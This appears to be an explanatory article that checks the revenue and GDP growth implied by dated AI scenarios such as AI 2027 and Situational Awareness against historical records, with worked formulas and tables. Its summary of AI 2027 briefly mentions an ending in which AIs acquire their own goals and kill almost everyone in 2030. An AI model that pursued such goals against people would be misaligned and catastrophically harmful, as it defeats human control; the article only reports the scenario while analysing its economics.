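# Economic growth and company revenue implied by AI scenarios, compared with the fastest on record

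## Dated AI stories and the growth figures inside them

A dated AI story is a narrative about what artificial intelligence (AI) will do and when. Researchers, executives and forecasters have published several since 2024. Each contains figures for economic growth, or enough dates and quantities to calculate them. The yearly growth that a story requires, whether stated or calculated, is its implied rate. Readers can compare this rate with the historical maximum, the fastest growth observed for the same kind of unit (a company, an industry, a country) at a similar starting size and over a similar length of time.

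Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the story AI 2027, starts from OpenAI's revenue of $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024, and projects that the leading AI company will more than triple its revenue every year through 2027. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describe an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth in gross domestic product (GDP) rises to 15% a year.

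The 15% economic growth may be more unusual than the quadrupling of company sales, even though the number is smaller. A young company can multiply its sales by taking customers from other firms, but a country's economy grows only if total output rises. Tetlock (2026) and co-authors report that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect the US economy to grow by 2.0% a year in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run, so 15% would be more than seven times either rate.

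Eli Lifland, one of the writers of AI 2027, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that a scenario feels more pressing and real to readers than an abstract argument does. Growth rates in stories are worth checking because that vividness can lead readers to overlook a rate that would startle them in a table. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports a simulation in which world output grows 12% a year once machines perform 40% of tasks, and notes that East Asian economies reached about that pace at their twentieth-century peak. Economists of AI commonly use the term "explosive growth" for growth of 30% a year or more. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* considers the objection that 30% lies very far outside the observed range, but still concludes that explosive growth is plausible.

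### What the stories are and how their authors intend them

The best known of the stories is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027 and by December reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In one, the race with China continues, an economy of robots expands rapidly, and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and humans stay in control.

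AI 2027 is meant as a forecast. It states that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is "predictive accuracy", and in a footnote Kokotajlo and Lifland deny wanting to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. The slowdown ending is less of a forecast. The team wrote it second, as its best guess at what would have to happen for humans to remain in control from the same starting point, and does not endorse it as a roadmap.

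Even the main storyline includes many details that its authors considered improbable. Lifland told AXRP that they tried to depict what they thought most likely on the large points, such as the timing and the government's involvement, and to make the story as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He put the particular goals that the AIs acquire at perhaps 10% or 20%. The authors also regard everything up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than what follows, which includes the story's most dramatic economic growth. They think the progress in 2027 from an AI that is a capable research engineer to one that surpasses all humans could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. Dean describes his revenue projections as far more conditional on the story's rapid AI progress than his estimates of chip production.

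The year in the title was the authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance, were later. The two can be several years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to the years before 2027, 15% to 2027, 12% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2030.

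AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches top human experts across cognitive work. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began drafting the story in January 2024. By publication it had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. Several newspapers compared the old modal year with the newer medians, which are a different statistic. Lifland said the story kept its date because everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, and because moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting.

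Situational Awareness, a long series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, is also a forecast. Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, extended trends in computing power and algorithms to argue that AGI was plausible by 2027, with superintelligence soon after. Along with the forecast, he called for changes, above all much tighter security at AI companies.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives looser dates in his essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and a century of technological progress within a decade. The essay mainly illustrates how things could look if powerful AI arrives and goes well, although Amodei plainly believes such AI may come soon. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* compares Amodei's figure of 10–15% growth a year with Aschenbrenner's "30%/year and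 beyond", both of which the two men present as possibilities.

AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to control AI development jointly and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who helped write both stories, calls it a wish list and a road map in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says that in the plan America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would.

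These differences determine what a comparison with history can show. If a forecast needs growth far above anything on record, that is at least some evidence against it. In their illustrative scenarios, Jones and colleagues assume a path for AI capabilities and calculate what follows for output and jobs, without claiming that the path is likely. A critic can dispute the assumed path or the calculation, but objecting that the extreme case is improbable would miss the point. Improbability is an even weaker objection to a recommendation. Governments will probably not adopt Plan A, but that does not make the plan mistaken, just as a doctor's advice to stop smoking can be right even if the patient will probably ignore it.

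Plan A does predict what would happen if governments followed it. Alexander reports that these predictions include double-digit and even triple-digit yearly GDP growth, which would pay for a dividend to every citizen once AIs can do most white-collar jobs. If economies cannot grow that fast, the plan has a funding problem, even if its diplomacy is sound. Past growth rates are therefore relevant to the economic half of Plan A, much as they are to AI 2027.

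### The economic terms

GDP is the sum of value added, which for a single firm is its output minus the inputs it buys from others. If an AI company sells $10 billion of subscriptions and pays $6 billion to rent computers, its value added is $4 billion. The $6 billion enters GDP through the value added of the computers' owner and that owner's suppliers, so adding the two companies' revenues would count it twice. A $100 billion rise in a company's revenue therefore does not by itself mean a $100 billion rise in GDP, and the rise in GDP is smaller still if the company has taken sales from other firms.

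Nominal GDP is output at current prices, and real GDP is output adjusted for price changes. If nominal GDP rises 5% while prices rise 3%, real GDP grows by about 1.9% (1.05 divided by 1.03). Growth rates for countries are normally real, while companies report revenue in nominal terms. A few points of inflation hardly matter for a firm that triples its sales in a year, but inflation does matter when comparing that firm with one that was the same size forty years ago.

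When prices fall, revenue can grow more slowly than real output. If the price of a service halves and customers buy twice as much of it, revenue stays flat while real output doubles. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite an estimate that the cost of a given AI capability drops about fifty-fold a year. If that is right, the amount of AI work that companies sell could grow far faster than their revenue. Alexander also notes that the dollar amounts in Plan A need adjusting for extreme deflation.

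Annual revenue is the sales a company books over a full year. A run rate takes recent revenue, often a single month's, and scales it up to a year, so for a growing company it is larger than annual revenue. If a company's sales grow at a steady monthly pace that triples them over a year, December's sales times twelve are almost 1.6 times the sales of the whole year. Dividing that run rate by the previous year's annual revenue gives growth of 4.7 times, although annual revenue only tripled.

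For 2026, Dean gives annual revenue of $45 billion and a year-end run rate of $50 billion. These figures are hard to reconcile, because steady growth through the year at the pace in his table would put the December run rate above $70 billion. It is better to calculate the implied growth rate from two annual revenue figures or two run rates than from one of each.

For countries, the most important distinction is between catch-up and frontier growth. Catch-up growth is the fast growth of a poorer country that adopts technology and methods already in use elsewhere, as in the East Asian peaks that Epoch AI mentions. Frontier growth is the growth of countries that already use the best available technology, and it has to come largely from new ideas. According to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), GDP per person at the frontier has grown at about 2% a year since 1900. A story about superintelligence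 in the United States involves frontier growth, so a catch-up record shows that an economy can grow at a given pace, but not that a leading economy can.

### Two formulas

Stories often give a quantity at two dates and leave out the rate. The growth multiple, the ratio of a quantity to its value one year earlier, supplies it:

yearly growth multiple = (end / start)^(1/years)

A tenfold rise over three years is growth of about 115% a year, because 10^(1/3) is about 2.15. Each year's growth builds on the year before, so dividing the total increase of 900% by three gives 300%, which is far too high. The number of years is the number of intervals between the dates, so annual revenue in 2024 and in 2027 are three years apart, not four. Percentages and multiples are also easy to confuse. A quadrupling is growth of 300%, which is how Dean's table lists it.

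The gap between a modal and a median date matters because the annual growth a story requires depends on how long the rise takes. A tenfold rise requires an annual multiple of 3.16 over two years, but 1.58 over five. A story can therefore require an unprecedented rate on its own dates and a much less remarkable one on other dates its authors would find equally believable.

The doubling time is the number of years a quantity takes to double at a constant growth rate g, written as a decimal (0.15 for 15%). Setting (1 + g)^T equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives:

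doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

At 15% annual growth, for instance, the doubling time is 0.693 divided by 0.140, or about five years. The table gives the doubling time for the rates that come up most often, and the size an economy would reach after a decade.

| Growth per year | Yearly multiple | Doubling time | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 35 years | 1.2 |
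| 10% | 1.10 | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 15% | 1.15 | 5.0 years | 4.0 |
| 30% | 1.30 | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1 year | 1,024 |

The popular shortcut for estimating doubling time, dividing 70 by the annual percentage growth rate, works at 2% but fails at the rates in some AI stories. At 100%, it gives 0.7 years instead of the correct one year.

Some authors give doubling times instead of growth rates. A doubling time of T years converts to a yearly growth rate of g = 2^(1/T) − 1. The AI Futures Project writes that the modern human economy doubles every twenty years or so, that fast developers such as China have sometimes doubled theirs in under a decade, and that the robot economy of AI 2027 would double in about a year. These convert to yearly growth of about 3.5%, more than 7%, and about 100%. The last figure covers only the new factories and their robots. If they made up 1% of an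 economy, they would add one percentage point to GDP growth in the year they doubled.

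## Working out the company revenue a story implies

Revenue is easier to extract from a dated AI story than GDP growth, because authors usually give it in dollars with a year attached. Most mistakes come from the labels. Two readers can both take "2026 revenue" from the same story and mean different companies, different periods or different versions of the text. Working in a fixed order avoids most of these mix-ups:

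1. Copy out every revenue figure in the story and its supplements, with the date it applies to.
2. Identify whose revenue it is. It may belong to one named company, to whichever company is ahead, or to a whole group.
3. Separate annual revenue from run rates, and check whether the figure includes money that sales partners keep.
4. Note which version of the text the figure comes from, since authors revise stories after publication.
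5. Divide annual revenue by annual revenue, or run rate by run rate, and convert the ratio to a yearly multiple.

Many stories follow "the leading company", which need not be the same firm throughout. Suppose company A grows from $20 billion to $40 billion in a year while company B grows from $10 billion to $70 billion. The leader's revenue has grown by a factor of 3.5, from A's $20 billion to B's $70 billion, but B's own revenue has grown by a factor of 7. Whenever the lead changes hands, the new leader must have grown by a larger factor than the story's figures for "the leader", because it started with less revenue than the old one.

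Sales through partners can also distort growth estimates, because revenue from them can be counted gross or net. If a cloud company sells $10 billion of an AI developer's services and passes on $8 billion to the developer, the developer's revenue is $10 billion gross and $8 billion net. Starting from the net figure and ending with the gross one would make revenue appear to grow 25% even if sales hadn't changed.

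### AI 2027

AI 2027's revenue figures for OpenBrain are spread across its main text, its supplements and a later review, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The review gives the company's predicted run rate as $18 billion for the end of 2025 and $55 billion "by 2026". The $55 billion must refer to the end of 2026, because $18 billion is the figure for the start of that year. However, the side panel for 2026 in the July 2026 version of AI 2027 shows revenue of $35 billion, labelled "2026 annual".

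The $35 billion and the $55 billion look inconsistent, but they describe nearly the same path. Let R0 be the run rate at the start of the year and R1 the run rate at the end. If revenue grows at a steady exponential pace, the run rate after a fraction t of the year is R0 × (R1/R0)^t. Adding up that pace over the whole year (integrating from t = 0 to t = 1) gives the sales the company actually books:

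annual revenue = (R1 − R0) / ln(R1/R0)

With R0 at $18 billion and R1 at $55 billion, dividing the difference of $37 billion by the natural logarithm of the ratio, 1.117, gives annual revenue of about $33 billion. The formula treats a run rate as the pace at a single instant, but companies normally calculate it by multiplying a month's sales by twelve. Adding up twelve months of growing sales on that basis gives $34.7 billion, which rounds to the figure on the panel.

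The story implies that revenue grows by a factor of 3.06 in 2026, the ratio of the two run rates. Dividing the panel's $35 billion by the $18 billion run rate would understate this growth, suggesting that revenue less than doubles. In *Footnotes*, Kokotajlo and Lifland also have the revenues of AI companies triple during 2025, which is about the same pace.

An option in the Manifold prediction market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gives a different figure for the story's 2026 annual revenue, $45 billion, which also appears in Dean's supplement. The market's creator may have copied it from there, but the option also uses the panel's wording, "2026 annual", so the panel may once have shown $45 billion. Either way, the figure doesn't fit the run rates. To book $45 billion in 2026 after starting the year at a run rate of $18 billion, OpenBrain would have to end it at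 about $91 billion, a fivefold rise.

The choice between $35 billion and $45 billion also determines whether OpenBrain's revenue covers its computing costs for 2026, which both the panel and Dean's table put at $40 billion. With $35 billion, the company needs outside money even before paying salaries.

The usual figure for mid-2027 is a run rate of $100 billion, from FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027*. FutureSearch is a forecasting company that co-wrote parts of the story. Critics also quote $140 billion for 2027 as a whole, which is the authors' own figure for annual revenue, from Dean's table.

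A figure of $191 billion a year for October 2027 is less certain because it comes second-hand, from a critic who cited the story's side panel in August 2025. It is consistent with the $140 billion, though. If revenue grows 3.1 times over 2027 and totals $140 billion, the run rate has to climb from about $75 billion to about $234 billion, passing $185 billion in mid-October and $194 billion at the end of the month.

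| Period | Revenue | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $14 billion | Annual | Dean |
| End of 2025 | $18 billion | Run rate | AI Futures Project |
| 2026 | $35 billion | Annual | AI 2027, side panel |
| 2026 | $45 billion | Annual | Dean; Manifold |
| End of 2026 | $50 billion | Run rate | Dean |
| End of 2026 | $55 billion | Run rate | AI Futures Project |
| Mid-2027 | $100 billion | Run rate | FutureSearch |
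| 2027 | $140 billion | Annual | Dean |
| October 2027 | $191 billion | Probably a run rate | A critic's account of the side panel |

The table contains two different revenue paths. One has run rates of $18 billion, $55 billion and $100 billion, and the other has annual revenues of $14 billion, $45 billion and $140 billion. In mid-2027, a company on the annual-revenue path would have a run rate of about $133 billion, a third more than FutureSearch's $100 billion.

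Joining the two paths produces an acceleration that the authors may never have intended. Revenue rises from $100 billion at the end of June 2027 to $191 billion at the end of October, a rate of almost sevenfold a year. In the story, OpenBrain releases a cheap and very capable model called Agent-3-mini in July, which could explain the acceleration, but it seems more likely that nobody reconciled the two sets of estimates.

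On either path, the leading company has to slightly more than triple its revenue every year, so the choice of path affects the revenue level much more than the growth rate. Revenue that rises from $18 billion at the end of 2025 to $100 billion eighteen months later grows by a factor of 3.1 a year. In Dean's annual figures, it grows by a factor of 3.5 in 2025, 3.2 in 2026 and 3.1 in 2027.

### Where the $100 billion was to come from

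Dividing a revenue total among products makes it easier to judge whether customers would plausibly pay it. FutureSearch did this for OpenAI, which it considered the likely leader. It started from run rates in early 2025 and asked what could bring the company to $100 billion by June 2027. The last column below is calculated from its figures, assuming an interval of two and a quarter years.

| Product | Early 2025 | June 2027 | Total growth | Growth per year |
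|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer subscriptions | $3.8 billion | $14.5 billion | 3.8× | 1.8× |
| Enterprise software | $2.3 billion | $17.4 billion | 7.6× | 2.5× |
| Agents | $0.5 billion | $62.6 billion | 125× | 8.6× |
| Total | $6.6 billion | $94.5 billion | 14.3× | 3.3× |

The accompanying text gives a total of $99 billion, about $4.5 billion more than the sum of the rows. The rows leave out OpenAI's API, which lets other firms' software call its models directly, and this may explain the difference.

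Agents are AI systems that carry out whole tasks or jobs with little supervision. They supply about two-thirds of the total because FutureSearch began with the target and found that existing products could not reach it. Consumer subscriptions and enterprise software come to $32 billion even at fast growth. FutureSearch also considered API sales but rejected them as a major driver because it expected agents to bring in far more. That left more than $60 billion to come from agents, a business that barely existed in early 2025.

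FutureSearch names five kinds of work that agents could take over: personal assistance, customer service, general knowledge work, software engineering, and research and development. It bases its case for the size of the market on wages, which total trillions of dollars a year for the world's knowledge workers. Office software sells for a small sum per user, but a company might pay a large fraction of a salary for an agent that replaces a worker. At an assumed price of $20,000 a year, $62.6 billion would pay for about 3.1 million agents, a small number compared with the world's office workforce, so the market looks big enough. The harder requirement is that, within about two years, agents become reliable enough for employers to trust them with whole jobs.

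FutureSearch offered the breakdown as an account of what the story's revenue would require, not as the most likely outcome. Its separate forecast of OpenAI's revenue, which does not assume the events of AI 2027, had a median of $9 billion for enterprise software by 2027, about half of the $17.4 billion in the table. FutureSearch called even the $9 billion "aggressive but not unrealistic". If enterprise software brought in $9 billion, agents would need to bring in more than $75 billion to reach the same target.

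*Comments on “AI 2027”*, a critique from 2025, calls the $140 billion for 2027 implausible. It reads the figure as a forecast for OpenAI and compares it with the company's own forecast at the time, in which revenue passed $125 billion only in 2029. From $4 billion in 2024, revenue would have to double every year to match OpenAI's forecast and more than triple every year to match the story.

The AI 2027 team disputed this reading in a reply, saying that OpenBrain stands for whichever of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI earns the most from AI. The team also said that $140 billion was an estimate of what a company would earn if it had the AI systems in the story, not a median forecast for the real world. It thought the number might even be conservative for such a company.

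The critic accepted the AI systems for the sake of argument but still doubted the revenue, partly because FutureSearch had estimated 27 million paying subscribers for April 2025, when the actual number was 20 million. Correcting this error has a small direct effect, since reducing consumer revenue in proportion lowers the total by less than $4 billion. But to the critic, the error suggested that the rest of the model, which couldn't be checked yet, was also too optimistic.

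The time it takes to sell to businesses was a more serious worry. The breakdown gives OpenAI something close to a monopoly on agents, but in the story OpenBrain leads its rivals by only three to nine months. Large companies often take longer than that to sign a major software contract, so competitors could catch up before many customers had committed. This objection applies to the $62.6 billion on which the whole projection depends. Better AI alone would not answer it, because it concerns how quickly revenue follows capability.

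### Situational Awareness and OpenAI's own projections

Aschenbrenner's essays contain a revenue claim too. AI Prophecy Index, a site that scores public predictions about AI, summarises it as major tech companies reaching at least $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026. It is unclear from this summary whether the $100 billion is for each company or for all of them combined.

The growth required depends heavily on whether one company or four together must reach $100 billion. According to FutureSearch, Microsoft reported an AI run rate of $13 billion in February 2025. To reach $100 billion alone by June 2026, sixteen months later, its AI revenue would have to grow by a factor of 4.6 a year. If four companies had each started from $13 billion, their combined revenue would have to grow by a factor of only 1.6 a year. These calculations use run rates, and a full year's sales of $100 billion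 by mid-2026 would require faster growth. The claim also covers a different kind of firm from OpenBrain, since part of Microsoft's AI revenue is rent that OpenAI pays for computers.

OpenAI's forecasts of its own revenue are useful to compare with the stories because the company knows its orders and prices. But it also shows the forecasts to investors, which gives it a reason to be optimistic. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* reports that the 2025 version started from $13 billion in 2025 and multiplied revenue by 2.3 in 2026, 2 in 2027 and 1.6 in 2028. That implies revenue of about $30 billion, $60 billion and $96 billion in those years, almost doubling each year on average.

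OpenAI expected revenue of $30 billion in 2026, close to the $35 billion on AI 2027's panel, so a reader who finds the story's 2026 figure reasonable is accepting little more than OpenAI's own business plan. For 2027, OpenAI expected $60 billion, while the story's supplement gives $140 billion. In the story, AI systems begin to replace researchers and office workers that year.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more optimistic in public. Ma (2025) reports that the investor Brad Gerstner asked him on a podcast how a company with a reported $13 billion in annual revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Altman answered that revenue was "well more" than $13 billion. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), he also suggested that OpenAI would reach $100 billion by 2027, a year or two before most estimates. If he meant annual revenue, it would have to multiply by 2.8 each year from $13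 billion. If he meant the run rate at the end of 2027, it would have to multiply by about 2.2 each year from $20 billion at the end of 2025.

In February 2026, a new OpenAI forecast extended to 2030. Ghaffary (2026), in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, attributes the figure to one unnamed person familiar with the matter. To go from $13 billion in 2025 to $280 billion in 2030, revenue would have to multiply by 1.85 each year. The $125 billion for 2029 that the 2025 critique cited comes from a forecast made about a year earlier, so the two figures together don't show that OpenAI expected its revenue to more than double in 2030 alone.

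A more recent projection covers only the end of 2026. FutureSearch, citing Bloomberg reporting from October 2026, says that OpenAI's run rate was nearly $50 billion at the end of September and that the company projected $70 billion for the end of December. The September figure is net, so it includes only OpenAI's own share of what partners sell. If the December figure is also net, OpenAI was projecting growth of about 40% in three months, a pace that would multiply revenue by 3.8 over a full year. If it is gross, it also includes the partners' share, and part of the increase comes only from the change in counting.

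### Stories that describe capabilities but give no revenue

Some stories describe what AI systems can do in a given year but don't mention sales, so a reader needs a rule for converting capability into revenue. The AI 2027 team published one in August 2026 as part of its forecasting model. The rule measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and compares that score with the revenue run rate of the leading AI developer, excluding chipmakers such as Nvidia.

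The team found that revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index. If R0 is the run rate when the score is E0, the run rate at a later score E is:

R = R0 × 10^((E − E0)/15)

The team prefers this formula to simply extrapolating revenue over time. If data centre construction slows, or if AI speeds up AI research, capability will depart from its old trend, and the formula's revenue estimate will change accordingly.

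In mid-2026 the index was rising by about 15 points a year. At that pace the formula gives tenfold revenue growth every year, which is also how fast Anthropic's run rate had grown for several years. The team assumes revenue is currently growing only fivefold to sevenfold a year, because it expects the tenfold growth to slow soon. It chose this lower figure by judgement rather than deriving it from the fit, partly to allow for influences on revenue that the formula leaves out.

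The adjustment has a large effect over more than one year. If a story's leading company starts with a run rate of $50 billion and its best model gains 30 points in two years, the unadjusted formula multiplies revenue by 100 and gives $5 trillion. The adjusted formula, which multiplies revenue by 5 to 7 for every 15 points, gives between $1.25 trillion and $2.45 trillion. All of these figures are enormous, but the highest is four times the lowest, so an estimate from this method should always be a range.

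The team's list of omissions includes the share of computing power that a company spends on serving customers and the profit margin on that service. AI 2027 shows how much the share can matter. In Dean's projections, it falls from 33% of the leading company's computing power in 2024 to 13% in the last quarter of 2027, because the company diverts the rest to its own research. The computing power available to customers still grows roughly 27-fold, from the equivalent of 75,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 2 million, while annual revenue grows 35-fold.

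OpenBrain also keeps its best models to itself for months. A company cannot charge for a system it has not released, so the formula should use the score of the best model on sale. In a story about secret research, that score could be several points below the best internal model's, and each 5 points changes the unadjusted estimate by a factor of more than two.

These omissions may explain why the story's revenue is lower than its authors' later rule implies. Under that rule, revenue would grow 5 to 7 times from the $55 billion run rate at the end of 2026, reaching between $275 billion and $385 billion a year later. Dean's table implies about $234 billion, even though capability in the story rises far faster than usual during 2027.

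The team also warns that revenue may not be an exponential function of the index, even if everything else stays constant. If it is one now, it cannot remain so for long. In August 2026 Epoch AI estimated that sales of Claude and GPT models were approaching $10 billion a month, or around one-thousandth of the world economy, and that frontier AI revenue was growing about threefold a year. At that rate, it would match the whole world economy in about six years, a calculation Epoch AI presents as deliberately naive. At tenfold growth a year it would take three. A reader can apply the formula with some caution to a story set in 2027, but for one set in 2030 the result depends almost entirely on when they assume growth slows.

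## Working out the GDP and sector growth a story implies

Few AI stories with dated events give GDP for a particular year. Some give a GDP growth rate, some describe how fast one sector grows, and some describe only what AI systems can do. A stated GDP growth rate is the best starting point because it needs the least guesswork, and sector growth is the next best. Estimating GDP from AI capabilities is the last resort because it requires a whole economic model.

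### Stories that state GDP growth

To compare a stated growth rate with history, we need to know which economy and years it covers, and whether it is a peak or an average. Aschenbrenner's claim, as quoted by OODA Loop, is that the decade ahead "could see" growth of 30% a year and beyond. It doesn't specify how long that growth lasts, so either one such year or ten would satisfy it. Amodei's range of 10–15% also comes without a duration.

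Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people in a widely shared tweet to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. OODA Loop converts this to growth of 100% a year, which assumes a doubling every year, but the phrase doesn't specify the number of doublings. Two doublings in a decade require growth of only 15% a year, and three require 23%.

AI 2027 gives no figure for GDP growth. It describes GDP as "ballooning" in December 2027 and GDP growth as "stratospheric" in 2028 in both endings. The closest figure is the robot economy's doubling time of one year. The robot economy is in special economic zones, where AIs direct the building of robots and factories and governments waive most regulation. The estimate is for zones cut off from the rest of the economy. AI Futures Project expects the zones to double faster because they can trade with it.

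According to an appendix, economic growth in the story accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years. Starting from today's doubling time of twenty years, output would double every 0.63 years (20 divided by 10^1.5), or about seven and a half months, and triple each year. The appendix doesn't specify whether this applies to total output or only to the robot economy. The robot economy seems more likely, since the rate fits the zones' doubling time once trade has shortened it. The distinction matters less by early 2030, when robots have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean.

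The evidence behind the one-year doubling is weak. AI Futures Project calculates that Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tons itself. The project suggests that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself at a similar pace. But a car factory assembles parts that other factories make, and the calculation leaves out the weight of those factories.

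AI 2040: Plan A has a footnote, quoted by a reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, in which world GDP grows "roughly 200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s. As the reader pointed out, that must be a slip. The average person's real wealth also rises about 200-fold in the footnote, so the team almost certainly meant that GDP multiplies by 200. Over ten years, this requires average growth of 70% a year, so the plan's triple-digit years must alternate with slower ones or come in a burst. According to the footnote, world GDP would grow even more without the negotiated limits on AI progress and robot production.

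| Story or author | Wording | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 10–15% a year | 10–15% | 5.0–7.3 years |
| Situational Awareness | 30% a year and beyond | 30% or more | 2.6 years or less |
| AI 2027, GDP | "Stratospheric" | No figure | No figure |
| AI 2027, robot zones | Double in about a year, or faster with trade | 100% or more | 1 year or less |
| AI 2027, appendix | 1.5 orders of magnitude faster | About 200% | 7–8 months |
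| Plan A, world GDP | About 200-fold in the 2030s | About 70% on average | 1.3 years |

### Stories that state the growth of one sector

The robot zones are only part of an economy, and a fast-growing part can be too small to affect the total. If a sector makes up a share s of GDP and grows at a rate g while everything else grows at g0, the whole economy grows by:

aggregate growth = s·g + (1 − s)·g0

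Suppose a sector starts at 1% of GDP and doubles every year (g = 1), while the rest of the economy grows at 2% (g0 = 0.02). In the first year the sector contributes 1 percentage point of growth and the rest contributes 1.98, for a total of about 3%. The sector has now outgrown the rest of the economy, so the next year's calculation needs a new share. If relative prices stay the same, the new share is the old one multiplied by (1 + g) and divided by (1 + aggregate growth).

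| Year | Sector's share at start of year | Growth of whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 5.7% |
| 4 | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 13.0% | 14.7% |
| 6 | 22.6% | 24.2% |

The sector doubles in every row, but for the first two years GDP growth is no higher than in a good economy. In the seventh year it passes 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth. Working out the GDP growth implied by a booming sector therefore requires the sector's starting share of GDP as well as its growth rate, and the share is usually missing from the story.

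AI 2027 allows a rough estimate of robot production as a share of GDP. By the end of 2028, the American and Chinese zones together produce a million robots a month. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, a year's output at that rate would be worth $360 billion. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) projects US GDP of about $32.4 trillion for 2027, so the robots would amount to a little over 1% of the American economy even if all of them were American (first row of the table). Robot sales therefore cannot explain "stratospheric" growth in 2028. Investors also put trillions of dollars into the zones, and each extra trillion would add about 3 percentage points to US growth for a year if the workers and materials were not already in use elsewhere. The rest of the growth would have to come from AIs doing existing work more cheaply.

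Falling prices weaken a fast-growing sector's effect on GDP growth. The share s measures spending, while g measures the quantity produced. If a sector doubles its output every year and its price halves every year, spending on it stays constant. Its share never rises much above 1%, and GDP growth stays at about 3% instead of climbing to 24%.

If customers respond less strongly to lower prices, the sector's share of spending shrinks. Suppose the price must fall by three-quarters before customers buy twice as much. Spending on the sector then halves each year, and GDP growth goes from 3.0% in the first year to 2.5% in the second, then falls back towards 2%. An economy can automate part of its production extremely well and still grow at the pace of the parts it has not automated. Whether this happens with AI depends on how many new uses people find for cheap AI work, which most stories leave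 out.

### Why company revenue is not GDP

OpenBrain's revenue figures can lead a reader to overestimate or underestimate GDP growth. If its annual revenue quadruples from $35 billion in 2026 to $140 billion in 2027, the increase is $105 billion. US GDP in 2026 is about $31.5 trillion, so even if all of that increase were new American output, it would add only about 0.3 percentage points to growth.

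OpenBrain's value added rises by less than its revenue. If it spends $60 billion of the increase on rented computers, OpenBrain itself adds only 0.14 percentage points to GDP growth, and GDP excludes whatever the computers' owner spends on imported chips.

Sales to other businesses need a further correction. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI agents and charges its clients the same fees, its value added falls by $1 million, which cancels the seller's gain. GDP rises only if the firm handles more cases, or if the lawyers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere. These gains can exceed what the firm paid for the agents, and they don't appear in the AI company's revenue. The 0.3 points are thus an upper limit on what the company's own sales contribute, but its customers' use of AI could raise GDP by much more.

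AI construction has so far added more to GDP growth than AI sales have. Wachter and Wachter, citing Pantheon Macroeconomics, attribute about one-fifth of the 2.2% rise in US real GDP in the year to the end of 2025 to AI investment, or roughly 0.4 points. But investment adds to growth only while it keeps increasing. Wachter and Wachter put the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $381 billion in 2025, $755 billion in 2026 and an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027. Spending rises by $374 billion in 2026 and $335 billion in 2027, so the boost to growth would shrink slightly in 2027 despite record spending. Both increases are a little over 1% of US GDP, before subtracting imported equipment and data centres abroad.

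### Stories that give only capabilities

Many stories describe which jobs AI can do and leave the economy to the reader. The most usable conversion is the model in Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, the Anthropic Institute working paper that contains the 15% scenario. The model treats the economy as a large collection of tasks that people or machines can perform. Only cognitive occupations, which employ 62.4% of American workers, are open to AI. The route from tasks to GDP growth has six steps, here with the figures for the substantial scenario in 2030:

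1. Estimate how much of the economy's work AI could help with or take over. The scenario assumes 30%.
2. Multiply by the fraction of that work for which people actually use AI. At 40%, AI does or assists 12% of all work, or 19% of cognitive work.
3. Choose a productivity gain for those tasks. The scenario uses 0.45 in natural logarithms, which is a gain of about 57%.
4. Multiply the results of steps 2 and 3 by labour's share of national income, 60%. This gives 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, a rise of about 3% in the productivity of the whole economy.
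5. Add the effect of extra capital, since tasks that move from people to machines need more machines.
6. Compare GDP with its level a year earlier to get a growth rate.

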